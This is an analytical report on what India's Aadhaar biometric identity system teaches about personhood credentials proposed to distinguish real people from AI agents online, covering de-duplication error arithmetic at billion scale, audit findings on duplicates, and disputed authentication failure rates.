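# What Aadhaar's Record Teaches About Proof-of-Personhood Schemes Against AI Agents

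## What are Aadhaar and personhood credentials, and why compare them?

Aadhaar is India's national biometric identity system. It gives each resident a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints, iris scans and facial photograph, so that a bank or ration shop anywhere in the country can check whether the number belongs to the person at the counter. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) issues the numbers and runs the database.

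A personhood credential is a newer and much less tested idea than Aadhaar. It is a digital credential that lets someone show a website that they are a real person without showing who they are. Each issuer gives a person only one. Researchers proposed it because AI agents, software that acts online for a person or while posing as one, can now pass for people at low cost.

Both schemes depend on limiting each person to one ID or credential. Aadhaar is the largest attempt so far to enforce that limit, and its record goes back to 2010.

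### Why India created Aadhaar

Before Aadhaar, Indians proved their identity with documents such as a driving licence, voter card, tax card or ration card, but many had none of these. Larkin and DiResta (2025) report in *Lessons from National Digital ID Systems for Privacy, Security, and Trust* that a third of the country lacked even a birth certificate when the project began. For the government, this was mainly a welfare problem. The state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, reports in *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* (2021) that ministries struggled to identify the people their schemes were meant for, and that documents that were hard to verify allowed identity fraud and subsidy leakage.

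In March 2006 the government approved a unique ID for families below the poverty line. Officials then widened the plan to every resident, and a notification of 28 January 2009 set up UIDAI as an office attached to the Planning Commission, as the Ministry of Planning told parliament. Srikanth Nadhamuni, then UIDAI's head of technology, wrote in the slide deck *Measurement of Very Large Scale Biometric Systems* that duplicates and errors plagued the earlier databases, and that a unique number would remove "ghost" identities, meaning beneficiaries who exist only on paper. He already listed banking and access control as uses, alongside subsidies.

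The government told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that the Aadhaar number would prove only identity, not citizenship or domicile. To be eligible, an ordinary applicant only has to have lived in India for at least 182 days of the past twelve months, and at the time of the audit UIDAI accepted the applicant's own statement as proof. The number is random and encodes nothing about its holder. In this respect Aadhaar is closer to a proof of personhood than a passport is. UIDAI certifies roughly that one distinct person, with particular fingerprints and irises, enrolled under a particular name.

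### From enrolment to authentication

A resident enrols at a centre run by a government department, a bank or another public body, either directly or through a contractor. The operator records the resident's name, date of birth or declared age, gender and address, and optionally a phone number and email address. Applicants normally bring documents to support these details, but the rules also let an "introducer" or a head of family who has an Aadhaar number vouch for them. The operator then scans ten fingerprints and both irises, photographs the face, and sends all of this to UIDAI's central database.

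The next step, de-duplication, makes the number unique. UIDAI first compares the applicant's personal details with those already on file, then compares the fingerprints and irises with those of everyone else in the database. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India describes three matching systems from three vendors. If one system reports a duplicate, a second checks the finding, and staff can review the case before UIDAI rejects the applicant. An applicant who passes receives a letter by post and a lifelong number that UIDAI never reassigns.

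Not everyone goes through the biometric check. UIDAI takes no fingerprints or iris scans from children under five. It links the child's number to a parent's and asks for biometrics at five and again at fifteen. By March 2019 it had issued about 115 million numbers to children this way, and another 569,000 to people with no usable biometrics. For these two groups, who held about 9 per cent of all the numbers generated, UIDAI relied on paperwork to ensure that each person got only one number.

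Authentication is the later, everyday use of the number, and it is technically much easier than de-duplication. De-duplication means searching a billion records for a person, while authentication means comparing the person with only the one record they claim as theirs. They can show that it matches with a fingerprint, an iris, their face, a one-time password that UIDAI sends to their registered phone, or details such as name and address. Union of India's *Aadhaar (Authentication and Offline Verification) Regulations, 2021* (2021) provide for two kinds of service. One returns only a yes or no. The other, called e-KYC after the "know your customer" rules that banks follow, also returns identity details, and the holder must use a one-time password or biometrics for it, not just a name and address.

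In March 2026, Aadhaar had about 1.34 billion live holders and had completed more than 170 billion authentications, or roughly 127 per holder, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Aadhaar is the world's largest biometric identity system* (2026). Larkin and DiResta cite more than 1.38 billion numbers generated by July 2024, but that total includes numbers no longer in force. IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026) reports UIDAI chairman Neelkanth Mishra as saying that by September 2026 the system was handling about 100 million authentications a day for more than 600 organisations and preparing for 250 to 300 million. At the present volume, a 1% failure rate would mean a million failed checks a day.

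### How such a system goes wrong

A false match happens when the system mistakes two different people for the same person. For example, a new applicant's fingerprints might resemble a stranger's so closely that the software flags the applicant as already enrolled. A false non-match happens when the system fails to match someone to their own stored record, as when a bricklayer with worn fingertips is rejected by the scanner.

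The effects of these matching mistakes on people and budgets have their own names. An exclusion error is refusing someone who is entitled, as when the bricklayer goes home without his rice. An inclusion error is accepting someone who is not entitled or not real, such as a dead man whose rations a dealer keeps collecting.

The harm a matching error causes depends on the stage at which it occurs. At enrolment, a false match shuts a newcomer out, while a false non-match lets the same person enrol twice. At authentication, a false non-match shuts out the rightful holder, and a false match lets in an impostor. A single "accuracy" figure is therefore of little use without knowing which comparison it describes. Plenty of exclusion also involves no matching error. For example, a clerk may type the wrong digit into a ration record, or the phone network may be down.

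### What a personhood credential is

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues set out the proposal in *Personhood credentials* in August 2024. The paper, which has 32 authors from OpenAI, Microsoft, the University of Oxford, MIT and elsewhere, addresses deception at scale. Running many fake accounts used to take many people, and the cost of their labour limited the problem. AI removes that limit because AI-run accounts are getting cheaper and harder to tell from human ones. AI can write like a person, appear on video and navigate websites. Adler and colleagues expect more sockpuppets (accounts in the name of people who do not exist), more networks of bots that come back under new names after each ban, and more AI agents that claim to act for a customer nobody can find. They report that even crude automation had already done damage in 2017, when nearly 18 million bot-generated comments compromised the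 US communications regulator's consultation on net neutrality.

The usual defences work poorly against this. AI systems can solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. Fees deter poor users more than profitable fraudsters. A selfie with a driving licence reveals more than the website needs to know, and AI can fake the selfie. Phone numbers and email addresses are too easy to collect. Adler and colleagues looked instead for things AI could not do, and in 2024 they identified two: appearing in the physical world as a person and breaking strong cryptography.

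In their definition, a personhood credential certifies that the issuer, the body that checks people and grants credentials, believes the holder is a real person who has not already received one from that issuer. This belief can be wrong. A personhood credential system has to meet two requirements.

The first is a limit of one credential per person per issuer. To enforce it, the issuer has to de-duplicate applicants at enrolment by checking whether each one already has a credential. The issuer also needs some protection against theft, lending and sale, so either credentials expire or holders have to prove periodically that they are still the person who enrolled.

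The second requirement is that nobody can link a holder's pseudonyms. Suppose a woman joins a forum and a dating site. Each time, her phone proves cryptographically that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The forum receives one pseudonym and the dating site another, and neither can tell that both belong to her, even if they compare records with each other and with the issuer. The forum can still recognise her pseudonym if she tries to open a second account, and it can bar her if she breaks its rules, without learning her name.

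The limit applies per issuer, so one person can hold several credentials. If a forum accepted five issuers and allowed three accounts on each credential, someone who qualified with all five could open fifteen accounts. Adler and colleagues deliberately accept this. They argue that a single issuer would have too much power over who takes part online, and that unlimited credentials would not stop anyone, while a low ceiling still hinders an operation that needs thousands of accounts. The credential therefore limits how many accounts one person can open, but it does not prevent a holder from handing a verified account to an AI agent.

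### How an issuer could know that applicants are distinct people

Adler and colleagues describe three possible roots of trust, which issuers can combine. The simplest is an existing government document. A state could offer one credential to every holder of a tax number, and a private issuer could do the same for passport holders. This works only as well as the underlying document. People without the document cannot enrol, and anyone who has two can enrol twice.

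The second root is biometrics, which are attractive because nearly everyone has fingers or irises to enrol. However, the issuer then handles sensitive data, and everyone has to trust the scanning hardware. The third is social vouching, in which people the issuer already trusts confirm that a newcomer is real. Vouching is a good way to show that somebody exists, but it is poor at showing that they have not enrolled before, because a person with two separate circles of friends could get a credential through each.

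Aadhaar uses all three. Documents support most applications, introducers vouch for some applicants, and biometrics are the main way it catches duplicates. The authors state that their definition of a personhood credential does not require biometrics, and they endorse no particular design.

The two requirements conflict when someone loses the phone that holds their credential. The issuer must cancel the old credential before granting another, or that person ends up with two. But an issuer that keeps no record of who holds which credential, which is best for privacy, cannot tell which one to cancel. Adler and colleagues suggest back-up codes, security questions or hardware tokens. They also suggest short expiry dates, so that the wait for a new credential is short, and point out that the person could turn to another issuer in the meantime. Recovery is easier for UIDAI, because it keeps a record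 of every holder under their name, and a holder can come back and update their fingerprints or address.

### Why compare them

Nadhamuni, a former head of technology at UIDAI, co-wrote *Personhood credentials*, as did Renée DiResta. DiResta and CJ Larkin later surveyed the national ID systems of seven countries, including India, for lessons that might apply to personhood credentials. They found that uptake was fairly high whether or not the law required an ID, probably because people needed one to get services. If personhood credentials spread in the same way, people may have little choice about getting one, even if the law makes it voluntary.

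The two kinds of system are also becoming more alike. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Instead Of Humans Trying To Authenticate, They May Delegate It To Agents* that Mishra expects people to delegate authentication to AI agents within about three years. The Aadhaar app already lets holders share selected facts, such as being over 18, instead of a copy of the whole card. Meanwhile, the company World now offers biometric proof-of-human tools to banks, according to Singal (2026) in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*. Aadhaar's selective sharing still falls well short of anonymity, because every Aadhaar number is linked to a named record.

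Aadhaar's record is evidence about personhood credentials only where the two do the same job. Both have to enrol huge numbers of people, refuse second enrolments and restore access after a loss, and India's experience is the best available guide to those tasks. In daily use, a fingerprint check at a ration shop depends on the finger, the scanner and the connection to a central database, whereas the holder of a personhood credential would use a secret key on a device. A lost phone would then be a problem, even though a worn fingertip need not be. Aadhaar's failure rates at ration shops therefore do not apply directly to personhood credentials, though much of the same problem would return if an issuer used biometrics to renew or recover them. Aadhaar's privacy record also does not predict what would happen under pseudonyms that nobody can link.

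| Feature | Shared or different | Aadhaar | Personhood credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per person | Shared | One number for life | One credential from each issuer |
| Enrolment | Shared | Documents or an introducer, plus biometrics for most people | Documents, biometrics, vouching or a mixture |
| Population scale | Shared | About 1.34 billion live holders | Most users of any service that demands one |
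| Recovery | Shared | Updates to a record on file | Back-up codes, tokens, short expiry or another issuer |
| Named or anonymous | Different | Named record | Separate pseudonym at each service |
| Issuer | Different | One, the Indian state | Several, public or private |

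## Can a system enforce one credential per person among a billion people?

Refusing second enrolments gets harder as the database grows, because the issuer has to tell each newcomer apart from everyone already in it. In 2009, before enrolment began, UIDAI's biometrics committee warned that nobody had adequately analysed how well fingerprint matching would work when a database grew from fifty million people to a billion, in a passage reproduced in *Aadhaar and Biometrics* (2016).

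### Why false flags grow with the database

Call f the chance of a false match when the software compares two strangers. Suppose N people have enrolled and an honest newcomer applies. The software makes N comparisons. It gets each one right with probability 1 − f, and all of them right with probability (1 − f)ᴺ. The chance that it wrongly flags the newcomer as a duplicate is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, or about Nf when Nf is small.

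The total number of false flags grows faster than this. The first person to enrol is compared with no one, the second with one person and the third with two. By the time N people have enrolled, the system has compared about N²/2 pairs and produced about N²f/2 false flags. Doubling the population doubles the risk to each newcomer and quadruples the total.

In January 2012 UIDAI published the measurements these formulas need. Its *Role of Biometric Technology in Aadhaar Enrollment* gave a false-flag rate of 0.057% against a database of 84 million records. According to Nadhamuni's slides, UIDAI ran 4 million records against the database, and the software wrongly flagged 2,309. Dividing 0.057% by 84 million gives an f of about 6.8 in a trillion.

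That is a very low error rate. The slides also cite a test by the US standards institute NIST, in which ten-fingerprint matching wrongly flagged 0.035% of people against only 1 million records. This implies an f about fifty times higher than UIDAI's, and Nadhamuni credits the combination of fingerprints and irises with a 10- to 100-fold improvement. UIDAI said in its press release that the system was making more than 100 trillion comparisons a day, so even its low f means several hundred false matches daily.

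N also has to include people who have died, whose records UIDAI keeps because deaths are hard to verify in India. *Towards Billion-scale Multi-modal Biometric Search* (Koner, Naik and colleagues, 2026), a paper by six UIDAI staff and two academics, puts the database at 1.55 billion records, about 200 million more than the number of live holders. The table applies the 2012 value of f to databases of different sizes.

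| Records in the database | Honest newcomers wrongly flagged | False flags in total |
|---|---|---|
| 84 million (UIDAI's test) | 0.057% | 24,000 |
| 1.2 billion (India's population when UIDAI ran the test) | 0.8% | 5 million |
| 1.55 billion (Aadhaar in 2026) | 1.1% | 8 million |
| 8 billion (roughly the world) | 5% | 220 million |

These figures assume that f stays constant and that the comparisons are independent, and neither assumption is quite true. UIDAI can lower f by requiring a closer resemblance for a match, but the software will then miss more real duplicates. The comparisons are not fully independent because some people's biometrics are easier to mistake for someone else's. Koner and colleagues point to manual labourers with worn fingerprints, and note that someone with one poor print usually has several. If false matches cluster on such people, they will bear most of the trouble,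 and the share of newcomers flagged will grow more slowly than in the table, because many of the extra matches will fall on people whom the software would have flagged anyway.

### Missed duplicates

The opposite error, failing to recognise a returning applicant, depends on how closely two captures of that person agree and very little on other people's records. If UIDAI keeps the matching threshold fixed, the miss rate should stay roughly constant as the database grows.

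In the 2012 measurements, the software missed 11 of 32,000 duplicates, or about 0.035%. UIDAI estimated that 0.5% of enrolments were repeat submissions. In a population of 1.2 billion, that would be 6 million repeat submissions, of which the software would miss about 2,100. UIDAI therefore expected to issue at most a few thousand duplicate numbers in enrolling the whole country.

This estimate depended on how UIDAI found the duplicates for its test. Nadhamuni describes a "relative" method, in which UIDAI compared the verdicts of several matching systems and had staff review the cases. A duplicate that every system missed would probably have been missing from such a test. UIDAI also tried 21,000 duplicates that it had confirmed from personal details and got comparable results, but Nadhamuni cautions that these people seemed to have better-quality images than the general population.

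### The dispute over the arithmetic

Hans Verghese Mathews, a mathematical modeller at the Centre for Internet and Society in Bengaluru, published the false-flag calculation in *Flaws in the UIDAI Process* (2016). He used the unrounded test result to get an f of 6.87 in a trillion and projected that 4.95 million people would match an earlier record by the time 1.2 billion had enrolled. Each match involves two people, so he estimated that 9.9 million people, or one in 121, would resemble somebody else closely enough to match. At 1.5 billion enrolments, it would be one in 97. Mathews concluded that the programme would "badly fail to uniquely identify individuals".

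Mathews's *biometric identification*, an earlier summary of his work, estimated how this would affect manual review. Among the first 100 million people enrolled, he expected about 534,000 matches, of which 34,000 would be false. Among the last 100 million of 1.2 billion, he expected 1.28 million matches, of which 780,000 would be false. The number of real duplicates hardly changes, because he assumed a steady rate of repeat applications, but false matches rise from 6% of the total to 61%. Most of the people flagged would then be honest, and a reviewer who had learned to trust the machine would wrongly reject many of them.

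UIDAI rejected the paper in *Erring on Aadhaar* (2016), which accused Mathews of serious mathematical errors and operational omissions and called the problem "non-existent". Mathews replied with *A request for specifics* (2016), which asked UIDAI to identify the errors. Its postscript reproduces UIDAI's answer. UIDAI objected that extrapolating from a single data point can mislead, especially in a system that combines several biometrics. It also said that its review process ensured that nobody went without an Aadhaar number because of a false flag.

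The first objection is weak. Prakash (2016), a colleague of Mathews, pointed out that UIDAI itself had written in a 2012 report that the false-flag rate "grows linearly with the database size". In the same report, UIDAI predicted that the rate would stay manageable at full enrolment but didn't say how high it would go. One data point does leave f uncertain, but UIDAI could have resolved that by publishing later ones.

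UIDAI's second objection is much stronger, because a false flag leads to a review, and two people with similar records can still each hold their own number. Mathews's figure of one in 121 estimates how many people the software would confuse with someone else, and is weak evidence of how many would end up without a number. The reviews also look feasible. At the 2012 pace of a million enrolments a day, a 0.8% false-flag rate would have meant about 8,000 reviews a day, compared with the 570 UIDAI reported at the time. But enrolment slowed as fewer people were left to enrol. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India records 28.6 million new numbers in 2018–19, or about 78,000 a day, which would mean only about 600 reviews a day at the same rate.

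The 2012 value of f may not still have held by then. Privacy International's *ID systems analysed* (2021) found that UIDAI published almost nothing about how de-duplication worked in practice, and reported that UIDAI had awarded a new biometric contract that year.

### What the national audit counted

By March 2019, UIDAI had issued 1.11 billion numbers through automatic matching and another 8.9 million through manual de-duplication, according to figures obtained by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India. It had also issued roughly 115 million numbers without a biometric check, nearly all of them to young children.

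The 8.9 million manual cases make up 0.8% of the numbers that UIDAI issued after a biometric check. For a database of that size, the formula predicts about 4.3 million false flags, so the count is roughly double the prediction. It would be a mistake to treat this as a test of the model, because the two figures measure different things:

- The audit counted numbers issued after manual review. It therefore left out honest applicants whom staff wrongly turned away, and any whom a second vendor's software cleared before staff saw the case.
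- Some people may have reached manual review for reasons other than an accidental resemblance. Nadhamuni's slides link 40% of suspected duplicates to irregular captures, such as an operator using their own biometrics to help a resident enrol.
- UIDAI told the auditors that detection improved after it applied accuracy targets to each vendor separately, so f probably changed over the period.

The number of duplicates is more troubling. By November 2019, UIDAI had cancelled about 475,000 duplicate Aadhaar numbers, more than a hundred times what its 2012 figures imply. At a miss rate of 0.035%, that many duplicates would have required nearly 1.4 billion repeat applications, more than the number of people enrolled.

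Either the software missed far more duplicates in the field than in the test, or many duplicates never went through a proper biometric check, and probably both happened. UIDAI told the Comptroller and Auditor General of India that de-duplication was 99.9% accurate but could be less accurate for people with poor biometrics, and it let operators force through a poor capture after four failed attempts. Some applicants also spoiled their biometrics deliberately. For young children, UIDAI had only personal details and a photograph to match, and it conceded that this matching may be less robust. It had deactivated about 4.1 million children's numbers because nobody had added biometrics later, and the auditors noted that some of these children might have enrolled again.

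The 475,000 cancellations almost certainly understate the number of duplicates, because UIDAI can cancel only those it finds. Some were reported by their holders. UIDAI's Bengaluru office recorded 5,388 such reports in five years, and UIDAI could not provide figures for its other offices. It said that an automated "self-cleaning" process also searched for duplicates, but did not tell the auditors how often the process ran or how many it caught. It also withheld the dates when it issued each person's first and second numbers. Without that information, outsiders cannot estimate how many duplicates remain.

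The cancelled numbers amount to about 0.04% of all those issued. The harm that duplicates would do to a personhood credential depends on who holds them. Someone trying to run thousands of AI agents as fake people would gain little if 475,000 people each had one spare credential, but a great deal if a few brokers had collected them. The audit does not break down the duplicates by holder.

### Would iris codes or newer algorithms solve the problem?

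With 8 billion people enrolled, a worldwide issuer would need an f of about one in 8 trillion, some fifty times lower than UIDAI's in 2012, to wrongly flag no more than one newcomer in a thousand. World ID, the credential offered by the company World, relies on irises to check uniqueness.

Koner and colleagues provide detailed evidence on what each biometric contributes. They tested a new UIDAI system, Bharat ABIS, on 20 million Aadhaar records, using about 38,000 known duplicates and 35,000 known non-duplicates, all adults. They set the threshold so that the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-duplicates, then measured how many duplicates it missed.

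| Biometrics compared | Duplicates missed |
|---|---|
| One iris | 85.5% |
| One face | 63.6% |
| One fingerprint | 60.3% |
| Face and both irises | 13.7% |
| Ten fingerprints | 1.3% |
| Ten fingerprints and both irises | 0.14% |
| All three types | 0.01% |

The same iris software did much better at authentication, accepting 96.85% of genuine pairs and wrongly accepting one impostor in 10,000. That error rate is tolerable for a single comparison, but checking an applicant against 20 million records would produce about 2,000 false matches. A search that large therefore needs a far stricter threshold, which also rejects most genuine matches.

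The 85.5% result shows that a good authentication score is very little evidence of how well a system de-duplicates. It is not an estimate of World's error rate, because World has its own capture device and matching software, whereas Aadhaar's iris images come from enrolment centres all over India and include many eyes with conditions such as glaucoma or corneal ulcers. NIST runs independent tests of iris recognition, but according to Koner and colleagues, they cover one biometric at a time and databases of up to 16 million people. Applying those results to 8 billion people requires the same kind of extrapolation that UIDAI criticised in Mathews's paper.

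The new system also missed more duplicates as the database grew. With false flags held at 0.1%, it missed 0.15% of duplicates against 1 million records, 0.4% against 50 million and 4% against 220 million. When the researchers allowed 0.5% false flags at 220 million, the miss rate fell to 0.3%. The upward trend is much clearer than the exact levels, which are uncertain because the paper reports miss rates of 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.28% for what looks like the same test on 20 million records.

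Allowing 0.5% false flags against 220 million records implies an f of about 23 in a trillion, more than three times the 2012 figure. At that rate, a system with the full 1.55 billion records would wrongly flag about 3.5% of honest adults. Koner and colleagues expect false flags to rise with scale, and say that covering the whole database will take "significant innovations" in design and engineering. They also say that only about 0.1% of cases go to manual review in practice. They do not say which database this figure refers to, but if it is the full live one, f has fallen roughly tenfold since 2012.

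Newer algorithms have therefore not removed the need for a second look, which is harder for a private system than for Aadhaar. UIDAI's staff can compare the photographs, names and addresses on two records. *BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes how World's published protocol splits iris data into secret shares, so that computers can check for a match without any one of them seeing the whole code. An issuer that kept only such shares would have much less to show a reviewer. It would need another way to clear an honest person, such as a new scan or a check of a different biometric, and at 8 billion people it might need to do so hundreds of millions of times.

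Accurate matching also does not guarantee one credential per person. Wang and colleagues describe a person who opens two enrolment sessions at the same moment. Each session checks a copy of the database that does not yet contain them, each correctly finds no match, and the issuer grants two credentials. They reproduced this failure on a model of an encrypted matching system other than World's. They propose rejecting any session whose copy of the database is out of date. This fixes the timing problem but not errors in biometric matching. In a separate face-recognition test, people who changed their appearance got past the duplicate check in 1.8% of attempts.

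### Issuers that rely on existing documents

An issuer can avoid the N² growth in errors by granting one credential per document number instead of using biometrics. Two numbers are either identical or different, so no honest applicant gets flagged for resembling a stranger. But the issuer then has to trust that nobody holds two numbers.

UIDAI chose biometrics because it did not trust India's documents to enforce one identity per person. It argued in 2012 that most IDs rest on a "breeder" document such as a birth certificate, so an error or forgery in that document carries over to every ID based on it. It added that even countries with reliable birth certificates had found it hard to enforce one identity per person. It also argued that names and birth dates cannot distinguish 1.2 billion people.

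A personhood credential issued from an Aadhaar number would inherit Aadhaar's duplicates in the same way, and the issuer could not detect them. The roughly 9% of numbers that UIDAI had issued without fingerprints or irises would also be backed only by paperwork. When UIDAI later cancelled a duplicate, the credential would keep working unless the issuer learned of the cancellation and could tell which credential to revoke. As with lost phones, identifying that credential would be difficult for an issuer that protects privacy by keeping no link between documents and credentials.

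Accepting several kinds of document makes enrolment easier for people who lack one of them, but it also creates duplicates. If an issuer accepts either a passport or a tax number, someone with both can enrol once with each, even if both registers are perfect, unless the issuer can tell that the two documents belong to the same person. That requires comparing names, birth dates or faces, which brings back the matching errors the issuer was trying to avoid.

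## How often does Aadhaar reject the right person?

Nobody outside UIDAI knows how often Aadhaar rejects the rightful holder of a number, and UIDAI may not know either. Published failure rates range from 1% to 49%, partly because they measure different things: some count scans, others count people or households, and some treat a day of repeated tries as one success. None is strictly a false non-match rate, because a rejected scan could also have come from an impostor or a mistyped number.

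### What each figure counts

In UIDAI's 2012 pilots, accuracy was 98% for fingerprints and 99% for irises. Results in daily use were worse. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Failure Rate of Biometric Authentication* (2018), a reply to the upper house of parliament, gives the share of biometric authentications that matched each year. The share was lowest in 2015, at 90.9%, and highest in 2014, at 95.0%. In the first three months of 2018, it was 93.5%.

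The ministry argued that a "No" is not a failure, since it may mean that someone attempted impersonation, entered the wrong number or placed a finger badly. This is partly right. The Quint's *UIDAI CEO Tries to Authenticate His Aadhaar, 19% of Attempts Fail* reports that UIDAI's then chief executive, Ajay Bhushan Pandey, gave the Supreme Court a log of 26 authentications of his own number, five of which had failed. The only biometric attempt failed because he had locked his biometrics. But when a farmer places her finger badly, Aadhaar rejects the right person.

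The 12% figure comes from the same court case, a challenge to Aadhaar's constitutionality. Pandey's slides showed the authentication success rate for government services falling from 96.4% in 2013 to 88% in 2018, according to The Quint's *Aadhaar Authentication for Govt Services Fails 12% of Time*. The rate for banks was 95.1% in 2017–18. Pandey explained that UIDAI counts an authentication as a success even if it followed several failures on the same day. The 12% therefore leaves out people who got through on a later try that day. He also said UIDAI had no data on how many people were denied services.

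Official figures for Aadhaar's success rate differ widely, probably because of repeated tries. UIDAI told the Comptroller and Auditor General of India that 70–72% of fingerprint transactions succeeded in 2016–17, rising to 74–76% in 2019–20. The figures given to Parliament were higher, at 91.1% for 2016 and 94.5% for 2017. If 29% of scans fail at random, 92% of people will get through within two tries and 98% within three, so both sets of figures could be correct if Parliament's counted people who succeeded after retrying. UIDAI did not show the auditors how it calculated its figures.

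Two other figures come closer to measuring how many people are rejected. The Supreme Court of India's *Justice K.S.Puttaswamy(Retd) vs Union Of India* (2018) reproduces a UIDAI table covering 616 million distinct holders who had used a fingerprint, of whom 37 million (6.0%) had failed. Another 10.9 million had used an iris scan, and 8.5% of them had failed. The table gives no period and does not define "failed". It more likely means people who never got a match than people who failed at least once, because more than a quarter of fingerprint transactions failed, and at that rate far more than 6% of users would normally have had at least one failure.

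*Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh* (Singh and Chhatre, 2019) reports that authentication failed for 94,030 (2.5%) of the 3.77 million ration cards that households tried to use between 1 and 16 December 2017. The failure rate was 5.2% in YSR Kadapa district and 5.1% in Vizianagaram.

Household figures miss some individual failures, because any member listed on the ration card can usually authenticate for the rest. *Authenticating Welfare Efficiency* (Mudliar, 2026) reports that many farming families in rural Rajasthan send their children to the ration shop because the children's fingerprints are more likely to match. In official data Mudliar obtained, children from households below the poverty line made up a disproportionate share of those authenticating. Such a household counts as a success even if neither parent can authenticate, and the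 child may miss school to do it for them.

Recent figures are scarce. The Pulitzer Center's *No Match* (2026) cites data from Rajasthan's state data centre showing that 76.3% of fingerprint requests from the department that runs pensions and scholarships succeeded between January and April 2025. UIDAI gave a similar national rate five years earlier.

| Period | What the figure counts | Failed |
|---|---|---|
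| 2012 | Fingerprint checks in UIDAI's pilot | 2% |
| 2016–17 | Fingerprint transactions, all India | 28–30% |
| 2019–20 | Fingerprint transactions, all India | 24–26% |
| December 2017 | Ration cards in Andhra Pradesh | 2.5% |
| Early 2018 | Biometric authentications, all India | 6.5% |
| 2018 | Authentications for government services, with same-day retries forgiven | 12% |
| Given to the court in 2018 | Distinct people who used a fingerprint | 6.0% |
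| Early 2025 | Fingerprint requests to one Rajasthan department | 23.7% |

### The claim of 20 million failures a month

Policy Circle's *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis* reports that 20.3 million of 312 million monthly biometric attempts fail. It says this 6.5% failure rate has not changed in over a decade.

Policy Circle seems to have calculated the 20.3 million, since 6.5% of 312 million is 20.28 million. The 6.5% almost certainly comes from the ministry's 2018 reply to parliament, which gave a match rate of 93.5%. Policy Circle cites UIDAI's replies to parliament for the pilot accuracy of 98–99%, and that figure appears in the same document. If the 6.5% does come from that reply, Policy Circle applied a rate from three months of 2018 to a different period. The rate also varied from year to year, as the same reply implies failure rates of 5.0% in 2014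 and 9.1% in 2015.

Policy Circle gives no source for the 312 million, which is inconsistent with UIDAI's totals. UIDAI's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) records between 1.6 and 2.5 billion yes/no authentications a month. Those totals include one-time passwords and checks of names and addresses, so there were fewer biometric checks, but still far more than 312 million. Biometric Update's *Indian mobile account links and Aadhaar authentications leap in February* reports 2.26 billion authentications in February 2023, most of them by fingerprint, which means more than 1.1 billion fingerprint checks that month.

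The figure of 20.3 million is probably too low as a count of failed attempts, because a 6.5% failure rate across 1.1 billion checks would produce over 70 million. It could still be too high as a count of people, since one labourer who tries six times can account for six failures, yet Policy Circle compares it with the combined population of Delhi and Mumbai. UIDAI could easily clear this up, but its *Authentication Dashboard* (2026) shows only authentication volumes.

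### Why scans fail

Manual work and age wear down fingerprints, as officials have repeatedly acknowledged, most recently in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Issues in Biometric Verification of Aadhaar Cards* (2025). The ministry's earlier parliamentary reply, *Failure of Biometric Authentication* (2022), also attributes failures to badly placed fingers and network errors. A member of parliament had asked what the government was doing about a mismatch rate of over 18%. The minister described operator training and iris scanners but neither confirmed nor corrected the figure.

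Some failures begin at enrolment, where operators could force through poor biometric scans. UIDAI told the national auditors that it allowed this so that more people could enrol. That was reasonable, since the alternative was to refuse people with bad fingerprints. But it left these people with a poor record to match against, and they would discover the problem later, at a bank or ration shop.

In Andhra Pradesh, Singh and Chhatre attributed about 92% of failures to biometric mismatch. The rest had causes such as invalid numbers or missing biometric data. A mismatch could result from a dirty scanner, a dry finger or a bad enrolment record, and UIDAI's error messages did not show the holder which had caused it. Singh and Chhatre suggested requiring "best finger detection", a procedure that tests a person's fingers to find the one that matches best. In 2025 UIDAI was still only encouraging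 organisations to use it.

Authentication can also fail because of equipment or connections. Mudliar describes ration shops where the machine cannot reach the internet or UIDAI's server is down, so people wait or make another trip. The official match rates count only requests that UIDAI answers, so they probably miss some of these failures. The government's Economic Survey for 2016–17, which the auditors cite, reported estimated failure rates of 49% in Jharkhand and 37% in Rajasthan, but only 6% in Gujarat. People's fingerprints are unlikely to differ that much between states, so equipment, networks and ways of counting probably explain much of the gap.

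In 2018–19 UIDAI completed 30.4 million biometric updates, and holders paid a fee for the 73% that were voluntary. The auditors took this high share as a sign of widespread authentication failure. People also update voluntarily after an accident or illness, and UIDAI recommends that adults update their biometrics every ten years. But hardly anyone was due for a ten-year update by then, because UIDAI issued the first number in September 2010. The auditors' reading is plausible, although nobody counted people's reasons for updating. The auditors also questioned the fee, because UIDAI could not say why authentications failed and holders were not at fault for poor captures.

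In The Wire's *Digital Exclusion*, Nikhil Dey, an activist in Rajasthan, says that people whose authentication fails get no explanation and are told to keep updating their data. He says that some pay bribes on top of the fee, and that corrections can take weeks or months.

The auditors found that UIDAI had no system for analysing failures. UIDAI replied that it does not receive location data with authentication requests and so had no figures by state. The government had already told parliament that the law did not require UIDAI to keep such figures (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, *Authentication Failures for Aadhaar Identity Verification*, 2018).

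This is a weak excuse, because the agencies that send the requests know a good deal about them. The Pulitzer Center describes officials at Rajasthan's data centre who watch requests arrive from across the state and have reports on which ones failed and why. Rajasthan does not publish these reports. When a member of parliament asked in 2025 whether any survey had counted the genuine beneficiaries whom biometric checks had rejected, the ministry listed other ways to authenticate and cited no survey.

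### Why a failure rate does not give the number of people refused

Suppose that 6.5% of attempts fail and everyone gets three tries. If each failure is unrelated to the one before, the chance of failing all three is 0.065³, or about 0.03%, which would leave about 27,000 of 100 million people without a match. But if the same 6.5% of people fail every time, retries don't help and 6.5 million people are refused. The failure rate on first attempts is 6.5% in both cases.

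Retries also affect the rate itself, because people who never match make more attempts than everyone else. Let p be the share of people who never match. They use all three tries, while everyone else succeeds on the first. The share of attempts that fail is then

3p / (3p + 1 − p), or 3p / (1 + 2p).

This equals 6.5% when p is about 2.3%. The table repeats both calculations for a failure rate of 25%, roughly what UIDAI reported for fingerprints in 2019–20.

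| Share of all attempts that fail | People refused after three tries, if failures are random | People refused, if the same people always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 0.03% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 1.6% | 10% |

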